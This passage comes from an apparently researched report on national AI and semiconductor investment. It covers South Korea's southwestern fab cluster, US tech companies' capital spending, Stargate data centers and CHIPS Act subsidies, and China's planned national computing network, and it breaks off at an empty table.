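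In November the government said it aimed to open new fabs at least two years early by speeding up permits and infrastructure (Wang 2026, *South Korea aims to speed up chip fab openings by two years*). This target is difficult to check in the southwest because neither company has published a completion date to measure it against.

### Was the site chosen for votes?

Conservative politicians attacked the southwestern cluster as soon as the government announced it. They argued that companies should decide where to build, and some warned that government interference would undermine the market. The southwest is a base of Lee's party, so an obvious suspicion is that politics influenced the choice of location.

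Some of the criticism came from politicians with regional interests of their own. Lee Je-young, a People Power Party member of the provincial assembly in Gyeonggi, where Yongin and Pyeongtaek are, argued that chipmaking works best when suppliers, workers and transport are in one place. He said spreading sites around to satisfy the regions would mean giving up national competitiveness (스포트라이트 뉴스's *이제영 경기도의원, 경기도 반도체 메가 클러스터 지원 조례안 본회의 최종 통과* (2026)). He was speaking five days before the June announcement, about a draft decree that would have limited officially designated chip clusters to areas outside the capital region. The final decree only gives those areas priority.

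The government replies that the companies chose to invest and needed a second base anyway. Their plans partly support this, because more than half of their money would still go to sites near Seoul, with the new region added to those. But the government has also made the southwest more attractive. Under the new decree, central and local governments may pay between 50% and 100% of the cost of infrastructure in a designated cluster, according to 권 (2026), in *대통령 직속 반도체특위 신설…반도체클러스터 '비수도권 우선' 고려*.

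Politics probably helped decide which region got the fabs. This would matter less if Gwangju were about as good as other sites outside the capital region, but the government has not shown that it is. The companies' spending will be better evidence of the site's quality than their statements at a presidential briefing. If they order machines for the first fab after the state has prepared the land, they presumably expect the site to be profitable.

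### Power and water

The four southwestern fabs would need 6.3 GW of electricity and 650,000 tons of water, presumably per day. By S&P Global's measure, 6.3 GW would supply about 4.7 million American homes. The first phase of data centers, at other sites, would need more than another 8 GW. Opposition lawmakers doubted that the southwest had enough power or water.

The climate and energy minister, Kim Sung-whan, promised to deliver power and water on time. The Korea Times' *Gov't unveils power, infrastructure plans to back megaprojects* describes plans to supply the fabs with renewable and nuclear power, and with water from multipurpose dams and other sources. The government also wants to reach 100 GW of renewable capacity nationwide, strengthen the grid and add storage. It is planning a separate electricity tariff for AI data centers.

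Fabs run day and night, but solar panels generate power only in daylight, so meeting a national target for renewable capacity would not be enough to supply the cluster. It needs steady supply, storage and power lines that are ready when the fabs open. The 2027 bill included 610.8 billion won for storage and other grid stability measures, but only 88.1 billion ($57 million) for underground lines and substations at new chip sites. Most of the money to connect the cluster will therefore have to come later or from KEPCO.

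Building near Seoul would not solve the problem. Yoo Hoi-jun, a professor of electrical engineering at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, points out that factories there compete with millions of residents for electricity. In a shortage, he says, politicians would side with voters and might shut factories down. The southwest could be easier to supply, but only if the grid is ready in time. When the chip law took effect in August, people in the industry said its success would depend on quick help with power and water, according to 이 (2026), in *'반도체 특별법' 본격 시행…업계 “인프라 신속 지원이 성패 좌우*.

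### Persuading engineers to move

The new fabs will need experienced engineers, most of whom live near Seoul. Lee Byung-hun, a professor at Pohang University of Science and Technology, said that moving existing staff was practically the only way to maintain the necessary expertise (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Labor, infrastructure remain hurdles for Korea's AI megaprojects*).

Yoo thinks good enough terms would persuade engineers to move to Gwangju. In the early 2000s, he says, Chinese companies attracted many South Korean engineers with triple salaries, free housing and international schools for their children. This suggests that engineers will move, but that persuading them may be expensive. Samsung and SK Hynix could afford higher pay at current memory prices, and labor is a small part of the cost of a $130 billion fab. A harder problem is that every experienced engineer who goes to Gwangju leaves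 a vacancy at Yongin or Pyeongtaek, where the companies are also speeding up construction.

Higher pay may not keep people there, either. Lee Jong-hwan, a professor at Sangmyung University, expects some recruits from elsewhere to leave after a few years. He wants the companies to hire more local people and work with the region's high schools and universities to train them. That would ease the shortage in the long run, but most students who enter university in 2027 will graduate after the government's 2029 target for the first fab.

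In response, the government plans to build new towns for workers no more than 30 minutes from their jobs. The proposed Mega-Zone Act would also reserve some new homes for employees. Suppliers would have to move as well, and many are small companies that cannot easily pay for a second site. Lee Jong-hwan argues that suppliers will need their own incentives.

### Laws and approvals

South Korea passed a Special Act on Semiconductors in February 2026, before the June plan, and it took effect on 11 August. The law allows for chip clusters, state help with their infrastructure and a special budget account. In July the government promised to revise it within the year into a law for carrying out large national projects.

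Some changes did not need a new law. On 25 August the cabinet exempted several of the projects from preliminary feasibility reviews, which test whether a large public project is worth its cost before the state commits money. The exemptions cover power and water for chip complexes, a cluster of data centers for testing South Korean equipment, and a program to commercialize South Korean AI chips. The exemption for the southwestern grants depends on the revised chip law. Skipping the reviews saves time but removes an independent check on whether the public spending would still make sense if fewer fabs are built.

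The government has also begun to ease building rules. Companies at Yongin have to revise their whole building permit when they add a structure during construction. The government wants to allow separate permits instead and expects this to bring forward 2.5 trillion won of investment, according to Financial News' *Regulations on semiconductors and rechargeable batteries eased* (2026).

The Mega-Zone Act, the most ambitious of the proposed laws, is still at an early stage. It would create industrial zones that cover several provinces or cities. Local governments and companies would choose from a list of about 320 regulatory exemptions, such as shorter environmental reviews and looser limits on building size. They could also ask for other rules to be suspended. Two committees would review each application, and the industry minister would designate the zone after the prime minister approved it.

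The number of exemptions is a poor measure of how much would change. 김 (2026) reported in *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다* that officials admitted they had not counted how many of the 320 already applied in existing zones. The most important change for chipmakers is in a separate bill from July, which would let officials handle permits, land purchases and design at the same time. The government hopes this will allow it to develop an industrial complex within five years.

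Disagreement over working hours has held up the Mega-Zone Act. South Korea limits the working week to 52 hours, and employers want an exemption for top researchers. They also want to average flexible hours over six months instead of three, and to keep workers on fixed-term contracts for four years instead of two. In August the industry and labor ministries disagreed about whether the act should include an exemption from the limit (이, 2026, *‘주52시간 특례’ 메가특구법에 넣나… 산업·노동부 신경전*).

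The Democratic Party avoided the choice by introducing two bills on 20 and 21 October, one with the labor changes and one without. Six business associations called the version without the changes "very regrettable" (박, 2026, *경제6단체 "노동특례 빠진 초광역특구법, 매우 유감*). The country's two main union federations demanded that the party withdraw the changes.

Seven political parties and 83 civic groups object to the whole law. In November, they called it a favor to the conglomerates that would leave the public to bear the damage (박, 2026, *기업엔 특혜 주는데, 주민 지키는 장치 없다" 정당·시민사회, 초광역특구법 일제 비판*). Conservatives, by contrast, say the state is pressuring companies.

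On 5 November the Assembly set up a special committee to combine the bills. People Power Party members had walked out of an earlier committee vote on creating it, according to 이데일리's *운영위, 초광역특구 특위 구성…국힘 퇴장* (2026). By 27 November, 150 days after the plan was announced, the review had still not started, as 정 (2026) reported in *1600조 투자 풀어줄 법, 150일째 심사 첫발도 못 뗐다*. The government wanted the law passed in 2026 and at least one zone in each region by mid-2027. The Democratic Party's floor leader has refused to set a date for a vote.

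| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Special Act on Semiconductors | In force since 11 August |
| Revision of that act | Promised for 2026 |
| Exemptions from feasibility reviews | Approved on 25 August; conditional for the southwestern grants |
| Gwangju airport site | Chosen; air base due to move by 2028 |
| 2027 budget and Future Fund | Passed on 2 December |
| Mega-Zone Act | Two bills introduced in October; review not begun by 27 November |
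| Faster development of industrial complexes | Bill introduced in July |
| Support for Hyundai Motor's investment at Saemangeum | Passed a committee on 2 December; needs another committee and the full Assembly |

The last measure contains 31 special provisions for North Jeolla, the province that received none of the southwestern fabs. Eight concern AI and data centers, and six concern robots and vehicles, according to *전북특별법 개정안, 국회 행안위 통과…새만금 '날개'* (김, 2026).

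### The 1,600 trillion won figure

The government's total has changed since June. In July the industry ministry expected the projects to attract about 957 trillion won of private investment. By 4 August it was using a figure of 1,600 trillion won, which the industry minister repeated at a public forum on 2 November. Wang describes this figure as planned private investment and converts it to $1.2 trillion.

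The larger total is weak evidence that companies have promised more fabs or AI data centers since June. It equals the sum of the regional totals that Lee of Pusan National University compiled in early July, which cover much besides chips and AI. The ministry may well have counted the same way. At June's exchange rate, 1,600 trillion won would be about $1.04 trillion, so about half of the $320 billion increase from $880 billion to $1.2 trillion comes from the wider count and half from the stronger won.

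Experts at the November forum were more concerned with what the plan funds than with its total. They said it concentrated too much on building fabs and data centers and should do more for non-memory chips, manufacturing data and the use of AI in industry (최, 2026, *김정관 산업부 장관 “3대 메가프로젝트로 저성장 끊어내고 AI 강국으로 도약*).

### The risk of a memory glut

IDC expects the shortage to ease before the first southwestern fab opens, even if it opens on the government's schedule. By then, Samsung and SK Hynix will have added capacity near Seoul, and their competitors are building too. Memory chips from different makers are close substitutes, so prices can fall quickly when supply exceeds demand.

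If DRAM producers worldwide doubled their output from its level in the third quarter of 2026, and the average price fell back to its level in the third quarter of 2025, quarterly revenue would drop from nearly $200 billion to about $89 billion. That would still be twice the revenue of late 2025, but producers would be making twice as many chips as they do now and paying for the new fabs from less than half the revenue.

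The government replies with Kang's argument that waiting would lose customers to rivals, and buyers' willingness to sign long contracts partly supports this. SK Hynix's contracts for 2027 and 2028 will help finance construction, but the southwestern fabs will open after those years, so the contracts do not guarantee buyers for their chips.

The companies' best protection against a glut is to build in stages, as SK Hynix has said it will. Machines make up most of the cost of a modern fab, and a company can put up the building first and order the machines only when it expects enough demand. A glut would therefore more likely leave the southwest with one or two working fabs than with four empty ones.

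The state is less able to delay, because it has to move the air base and provide power lines, water and roads before the first fab can open. It would be planning that infrastructure for four fabs. Lower memory prices would also reduce the extra tax revenue that pays for the Future Fund.

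## The United States: company spending, federal subsidies and foreign pledges

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, mostly for data centers. That one-year total is more than four-fifths of the $880 billion South Korea plans to spend over ten years or more. No national plan directs the companies' spending. Federal support is much smaller and goes mainly to chip factories. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have also pledged to invest in the United States in return for lower tariffs.

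American policy aims to lead the world in AI models and the computing power that runs them, and to make advanced chips at home. Companies pay for the models and computing power themselves because they expect to profit, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sets no investment total. The United States relies on other countries for advanced chips, and a recent shortage exposed the risk, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Chip factories cost more to build and run in the United States than in East Asia, so chipmakers would build fewer in the United States without subsidies or the threat of tariffs.

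### The four largest spenders

*Follow the CAPEX*, by the investor and blogger Fitzgerald (2026), collects the four companies' spending forecasts for 2026. Microsoft's third-quarter figure comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October | Spent in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
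| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | About $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Total | $630–660 billion | $720–740 billion | $210.2 billion |

Third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year earlier. The four had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. That leaves roughly $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, about the same pace as in the third. The year's total would be nearly three times that of 2024, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

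Amazon and Alphabet have both said they will spend considerably more in 2027. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion that year. It also counts SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI. SpaceX plans to spend up to $88 billion in 2026, which brings the total for five companies to as much as $828 billion.

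Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon spent $51.1 billion, or about 65% of its third-quarter total, on its cloud business and the rest on other businesses, such as retail and delivery. Higher memory prices also account for part of the increase since 2025.

Much of what the companies buy will also need replacing soon. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

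The forecasts cover spending worldwide, and the companies do not break them down by country. Microsoft did say in January 2025 that more than half of the $80 billion it planned to spend on AI data centers that fiscal year would go to the United States. The research group Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements, and finds more of them in the United States than in any other country. Together, the 99 can draw about 20.4 GW. The first phase of South Korea's data center plan, at 8.4 GW, would equal about 41% of that.

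### Oracle's borrowing

Oracle, a database company that now rents out AI computing on a large scale, is smaller than the other four and relies more on outside money. It spent $55.7 billion in the fiscal year to May 2026, $5.7 billion more than it had told investors to expect. Its shares fell 7% after it announced the results (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). It spent another $28.5 billion in the next three months.

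Oracle (2026) told investors in June that it had raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in shares during the fiscal year, and would raise about $40 billion more in the next. By September it had sold $20 billion of new shares. It owed about $125 billion at the end of August.

Oracle's customers also pay for some of the equipment in advance or bring their own, and by June these arrangements covered $75 billion of hardware. They reduce what Oracle has to borrow but also make its cash flow look stronger. Oracle (2026) reported that its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $5.4 billion in the quarter to August. Without $11.4 billion of customer prepayments, it would have been about minus $16.8 billion. Oracle must still deliver the computing that these prepayments cover.

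### Stargate: what is running

Stargate is OpenAI's program to build data centers. OpenAI announced it at the White House in January 2025 with Oracle, one of its main partners, and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The companies and their investors are to provide a total of $500 billion, and the goal is 10 GW of capacity in the United States by 2029.

In April 2026, OpenAI reported in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had already passed its goal to "secure" 10 GW of capacity, though a company can do that by signing a contract years before a site opens. That month, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimated that only 0.3 GW was running, all in Abilene, Texas. It listed seven American sites planned to total more than 9 GW.

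The table gives each site's planned power, including cooling, and its latest known state.

| Site | Planned power | State |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026; probably all eight running by November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | Construction well advanced in October 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Under construction in September 2026 |
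| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Under construction, with nothing running in July 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundation work in April 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundation work in April 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared by April 2026 |

Abilene has grown quickly since the spring. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two buildings were running by 1 November, bringing the total to 824 megawatts. Oracle has not confirmed this estimate, which Epoch AI based on how long the earlier buildings took. Even if the estimate is right, only about an eighth of the power planned for the seven sites is available. Epoch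 AI expects most of the other sites to be complete in late 2028.

The announced $500 billion is a poor guide to the cost of the projects now under construction. Epoch AI puts the cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion, or $26 billion per gigawatt of total power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a similar figure for that site, $32.5 billion for 1.2 GW. At Abilene's rate, all seven sites would cost about $250 billion, half of the announced total. However, the later sites will probably cost more per gigawatt because memory prices have risen, and OpenAI is adding sites beyond the original seven.

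### Private power plants and a 10 GW campus

Several Stargate sites will use their own gas power plants because connecting to the grid can take years. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* questions whether this has saved time. The first two buildings at Abilene went up in a record 12 months, but power and cooling problems took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter, and later buildings fell behind schedule. Meanwhile, a grid-powered data center that Amazon built in Indiana for the AI company Anthropic passed 1 GW in March 2026.

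Private power plants are expensive too. The head of Crusoe, the company that built Abilene, put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants but not chips. Cleanview gives $9 billion to $11 billion as typical for an empty building with a power connection. Crusoe's figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion for Abilene with chips included, because it would leave less than $7 billion per gigawatt for the chips, which is far too little. Epoch AI's estimate therefore probably leaves out much of the cost of the power plants.

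OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took over the extra capacity. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a much larger campus at a former uranium plant in Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own the campus and plans to supply it with at least 10 GW of new power. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that the first 800 MW should open in 2028 and construction will last until 2032.

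Nvidia is providing credit support for the first 4.25 GW of the Ohio project, which is to hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of its chips. If OpenAI gave up the lease and SB Energy had to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia would reportedly cover up to $105 billion of the difference. Nvidia is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. These arrangements make the campus easier to finance, but if AI demand fell, Nvidia would lose chip sales and have to pay on its guarantees at the same time.

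### Chip grants and the government's stake in Intel

The CHIPS Act of 2022 is the main federal program for building chip factories. By July 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded $30.9 billion in direct funding to 19 companies, including Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Micron. It had also awarded $5.5 billion in loans to two of the 19, according to GAO's *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025). In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent as much as that direct funding about every two weeks. Nearly 40% of the CHIPS Act projects are for the most advanced logic chips.

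By January 2025, another 12 companies had signed preliminary agreements for 18 projects, but these still needed a detailed review before a final award, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. Since July 2025, the Commerce Department has funded nine more projects, bringing the total to 49 at 24 companies. It has also changed the terms of existing awards to 14 companies, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026).

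An award is firmer than a pledge, but the government pays it out only as the company reaches agreed milestones. GAO found that recipients had completed the milestones due by April 2026, though some American fabs will open years later than first announced.

The Trump administration has also begun to ask for shares in return for funding. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share, about a fifth below the market price. The purchase used little new money. According to Project Blue's *US government acquires 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025), $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not received, and $3.2 billion from a program to make secure chips for the military. Intel had already received $2.2 billion in grants, so federal support totaled $11.1 billion.

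The deal is better for taxpayers than a grant in one respect, because they own shares that could rise in value. Intel issued those shares at a discount, at the expense of its other shareholders. But the government gave up some control over how Intel uses the money. The deal removed terms that would have let the government take grants back, according to Converge Digest, and the government's stake is passive. It therefore has less power to make Intel finish a fab than it had under the original grant.

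When deciding how much to award a company, the Commerce Department now considers whether the company will offer shares in return. Taking shares could reduce the program's net cost, but it gives companies less reason to choose an American site than a grant would.

### The tax credit

The chip investment tax credit may end up costing more than the grants. It refunds part of what a company spends on a chip factory and its machines in the United States. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 raised the rate from 25% to 35% for projects that start construction before the end of 2026. The credit has no overall limit, so $100 billion of qualifying spending would cost the government $35 billion, more than all the direct CHIPS Act funding awarded by July 2025.

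Companies can take the credit as a cash payment even if they owe little tax, so it also helps chipmakers that are losing money. It leaves the choice of projects to companies, whereas officials awarding grants can favor a particular kind of chip or a weaker company such as Intel. The credit applies to any qualifying plant, including one the company would have built anyway.

### Tariffs and permits

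Tariffs on imported chips are meant to encourage chipmaking in the United States, but they would also make American data centers more expensive, because those depend on imports. In January 2026 President Trump put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips and exempted those imported for U.S. data centers. The administration said it might impose broader chip tariffs later and let companies that invest in American production offset them. That threat can give foreign chipmakers a reason to build in the United States even while most of their chips still enter free of the new duty.

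The federal government also tries to speed up construction. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centers and their power supply, and to make federal land available. The Ohio campus is on a site where the Energy Department once enriched uranium. Federal officials license AI chip exports, including those to the Gulf states.

State and local governments control many of the other permits. In New Mexico, the state land office blocked a gas pipeline to the Stargate site in March 2026. Texas paused approvals of gas plants for data centers for two months, then permitted a 2.6 GW plant for the Shackelford County site on 19 November. The permit replaced one for 0.7 GW, which would have met less than half of the campus's needs. Texas may become stricter again. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, said during her campaign that she would pause all data center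 permits until the state had new safeguards, as Thomas (2026) reports in *Texas Clears the Way*.

Opposition to data centers is also growing nationally. On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for limits on data center construction, and voters approved dozens of local measures against AI infrastructure. Two days later OpenAI repeated an earlier promise to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need. It also promised to reduce their power use when grid demand is high and to stop asking local officials to sign broad secrecy agreements (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*).

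These promises address the fear of higher electricity bills but may make data centers more expensive. A company that pays for a new power line adds the cost to its project, and one that uses less power when demand is high gets less use out of its processors. OpenAI wants lawmakers to require all developers to cover their electricity costs, which would keep its competitors from gaining an advantage by refusing.

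### Pledges from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan pledged to invest in the United States as part of deals that lowered American tariffs on most of their goods to 15%. The pledges look similar in size, but the obligations differ.

| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | September 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Amount | $550 billion | $350 billion | $250 billion of investment and $250 billion of guarantees |
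| Form | Shares, loans and guarantees from state-owned institutions | $200 billion in cash; $150 billion for shipbuilding, which can include company investment, loans and guarantees | Companies' own investment; state guarantees for further borrowing |
| Who chooses the projects | The US president | The US president for the $200 billion | The companies |
| Pace | Projects chosen by January 2029 | No more than $20 billion of the cash a year | No yearly amount |

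Under the Japanese and South Korean pledges, a committee led by the US commerce secretary recommends projects after consulting the investing country's government, and the US president decides. The money can go to energy, minerals and medicines as well as chips and AI. The two countries share a project's proceeds equally until the investing country has recovered an agreed amount. After that, the United States gets 90%.

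Japan's pledge is the largest but may cost it much less than $550 billion. Its chief negotiator, Ryosei Akazawa, said in July 2025 that only 1% or 2% would be invested in shares and the rest would be loans and guarantees. Japan gets most of the money back if the projects do well, but it carries the risk of losses on projects that the US government has chosen.

South Korea's pledge is smaller but includes far more cash. The cash payments are limited to $20 billion a year, so they would take at least ten years. The yearly limit is about 31 trillion won, compared with 21.3 trillion in the 2027 budget bill for the Three Mega Projects and AI. The payments would not compete directly with that spending for funds, because South Korea has said it can cover much of its investment in the United States from earnings on its foreign currency reserves.

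Taiwan promised no such payment. Its companies are to build and own their plants, and the state will help them borrow. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the $250 billion included $100 billion that TSMC had promised in March 2025, before the deal. Taiwan's pledge therefore resembles the company investment in South Korea's domestic plan, while the Japanese and South Korean pledges to the United States commit public institutions.

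Only part of the money is assigned to specific projects. The first three Japanese-funded projects, which Trump announced in February 2026, came to $36 billion. The largest was a $33 billion gas power plant in Ohio that SB Energy plans to build for OpenAI's campus. SB Energy was still planning the plant in August. Japan has not necessarily paid for a project when it is announced. It has at least 45 business days after the president chooses a project to provide the first money, and large construction projects usually draw their funding in stages. Adding Japan's pledge to the cost of the Ohio campus would count the power plant twice.

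The United States enforces the pledges mainly through the threat of tariffs. If Japan declines to fund a project, Washington can raise its tariffs on Japanese goods. Trump threatened South Korea with higher tariffs in January 2026 because the National Assembly had not yet passed the law needed to carry out the country's deal. The Supreme Court weakened such threats in February, when it ruled that the emergency powers law Trump had used for many of his tariffs did not authorize them. But the ruling left in place the tariffs on cars and other specific products. These tariffs matter most to Japan and South Korea, so both still have a strong reason to pay.

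### Can the companies keep paying?

The four largest spenders built their data centers mainly with cash from their own businesses, and that cash is running short. Their combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the 12 months to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following 12 months. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow.

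Investors reacted badly to the October results. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of AI spending and partly because of a weak forecast from Intel. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, warns that heavy borrowing by technology companies could raise interest costs for other businesses, and that a slump in the technology sector would spread through the economy.

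Free cash flow also leaves out future obligations. Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. Meta is paying 20% of the cost of two data center projects worth $41 billion. The rest of the construction cost may never appear in Meta's capital spending, but the company will have to pay rent on the data centers when they open in 2028 and 2029.

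The companies reply that they have enough customers but too little capacity. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," said Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, but its cloud platform still grew by 48%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan," and expects the company's cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

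Oracle's figures are more specific evidence against overbuilding by AI companies, which should have lowered the value of old processors first. Oracle's customers used 97.9% of its AI processors in the quarter to August. When contracts for older processors ended, Oracle renewed or resold the capacity at prices 20% higher, although most of those processors were at least four years old.

This is good evidence that the industry needs the capacity it has now, but weaker evidence that it will need the data centers opening in 2028, when much more capacity will be available and the memory shortage may have eased. Some of the demand also comes from AI developers that themselves depend on investors' money. SB Energy's need for Nvidia's guarantee suggests that OpenAI's 20-year promise to pay rent was not enough on its own to finance the Ohio campus.

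A fall in demand would hit the weaker companies first. Microsoft took in almost $183 billion in cash from its operations in its last fiscal year and could slow its building fairly easily. Alphabet and Amazon have profitable businesses outside AI, although their commitments limit how quickly they can cut back. Oracle has large debts and owes customers computing they have already paid for, so it would have to keep building even if new orders stopped.

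## China: state-planned computing and home-made chips

On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centers. The government has since confirmed that it wants the network, but it has apparently not published that plan. In July it estimated the investment at 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) between 2026 and 2030, and it expects companies to provide most of the money. A shortage of advanced processors may limit the data centers more than a shortage of money, because export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China.

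### What became of the June draft

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central planning agency, was among the agencies drafting the plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026). State-owned telecom companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centers. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) reports that Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips, and that the data centers would form a single network by 2028. Government bonds would cover much of the cost, and state investment funds, bank loans and private capital would cover the rest. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and warned that details could change.

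Officials have since given a different account of who pays. On 18 June, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said market forces would play the decisive role in building the network (刘, 2026, *全国一体化算力网加快建设*). Another NDRC spokesperson, Jiang Yi, gave the 4 trillion yuan estimate on 31 July and said computing relies mainly on company investment (Xinhua, 2026, *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan*). The 2 trillion yuan could be the state-led half of the 4 trillion, or the government may have dropped the idea of paying mainly with bonds. Officials do not appear to have explained how the two figures relate.

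State and company money are also harder to tell apart in China than in the United States. Spending by China Mobile and China Telecom counts as company investment, but the state controls both companies and can tell them to build ahead of demand.

The State Council, China's cabinet, discussed the network on 11 September and asked for better links between computing, power and telecom planning. *国务院常务会议研究算力网建设有关工作* (周, 2026) includes no budget and no quota for Chinese technology. The National Data Administration repeated the goal on 24 November, again without a budget, according to Yicai's *国家数据局组织实施数字经济发展“十五五”行动计划* (2026).

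The 80% quota may matter less than it seems, because stricter rules already cover some projects. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* reports that the government told data centers in August 2025 to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese suppliers. By November 2025 it had barred foreign AI processors from state-funded projects, and it reportedly told builders of projects less than 30% complete to remove any already installed. Published policy is milder. Guangdong, the southern province where Huawei is based, issued a computing plan on 26 November 2026 that only encourages data centers to prefer Chinese chips, according to Securities Times' *利好来了，事关万亿赛道* (2026).

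### Independence and wider use of AI

The network is part of China's 15th five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The plan calls for computing facilities at several levels and more progress on "East Data, West Computing", a program launched in 2022 that moves data processing from the crowded east to western regions with more land and energy (Wang and Wu, 2026, *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*). In April 2026 the Communist Party's Politburo made computing one of the "Six Networks", along with power, telecoms, water, logistics and underground pipes.

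The brokerage China Securities estimates that all six networks will cost more than 26 trillion yuan ($3.8 trillion), according to The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026). That total is a poor measure of China's AI effort because much of it would pay for dams, drains and freight hubs. The brokerage puts the computing, power and telecom networks alone at more than 11 trillion yuan, but that still includes a power grid that mostly serves homes and factories unrelated to AI.

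The government aims to become independent of American technology. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, an analysis for the German research institute MERICS, that this remains the top goal even though Washington has loosened its rules on chip sales. Arcesati expects Chinese officials to allow some foreign chips for the most demanding work while Huawei and other Chinese designers catch up. This would give AI developers better hardware now and still guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market.

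The other aim is to spread AI through the whole economy. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set the policy, known as AI Plus, with targets of 70% penetration for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Arcesati treats these targets as a guide to where officials and companies should direct their efforts, since nobody can measure "penetration" precisely. A better test of the policy would be whether output per worker rises in the industries that adopt AI.

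### Why connect the data centers?

Local governments and companies built many of China's computing centers separately, with different chips and software. Some stood partly idle while users elsewhere could not get enough computing. The network is meant to let a user in Shanghai send work to unused processors in Inner Mongolia. A central platform tracks which processors are free, and fiber lines carry the data there and the results back.

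Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's *Forum* that export controls are pushing China to get more work out of the hardware it already has. Sharing work between centers raised use from below 50% to full capacity on a network that the computer maker Sugon helps run from Zhengzhou, according to a Sugon executive cited in Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026). If centers across the country went from half use to full use, China would double its working capacity without buying more chips. But Sugon has an interest in reporting a good result, and few centers can stay full all the time.

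Some work is also hard to move. Training a large model requires thousands of processors to exchange results constantly, so developers usually keep them on one site. Answering users' questions is easier to spread out if the delay is short. Lines between the eight national computing hubs and every province now have delays under 20 milliseconds, short enough for most such uses. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal (2026) that matching different jobs to different computing resources was a very complex problem.

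The goal of a connected network by 2028 predates the June draft. An industry ministry plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, had set 2028 as the target for basic standard connections between public computing centers nationwide. By September 2026 the government could monitor computing capacity across the country, but moving work between centers is much harder when they belong to competing companies and use incompatible chips.

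### State funds, grants and loans

Public money reaches the industry through several channels. The table converts yuan at about 6.8 to the dollar where officials gave no dollar figure. The amounts overlap, so their sum is not a national total.

| Channel | Amount | Period | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
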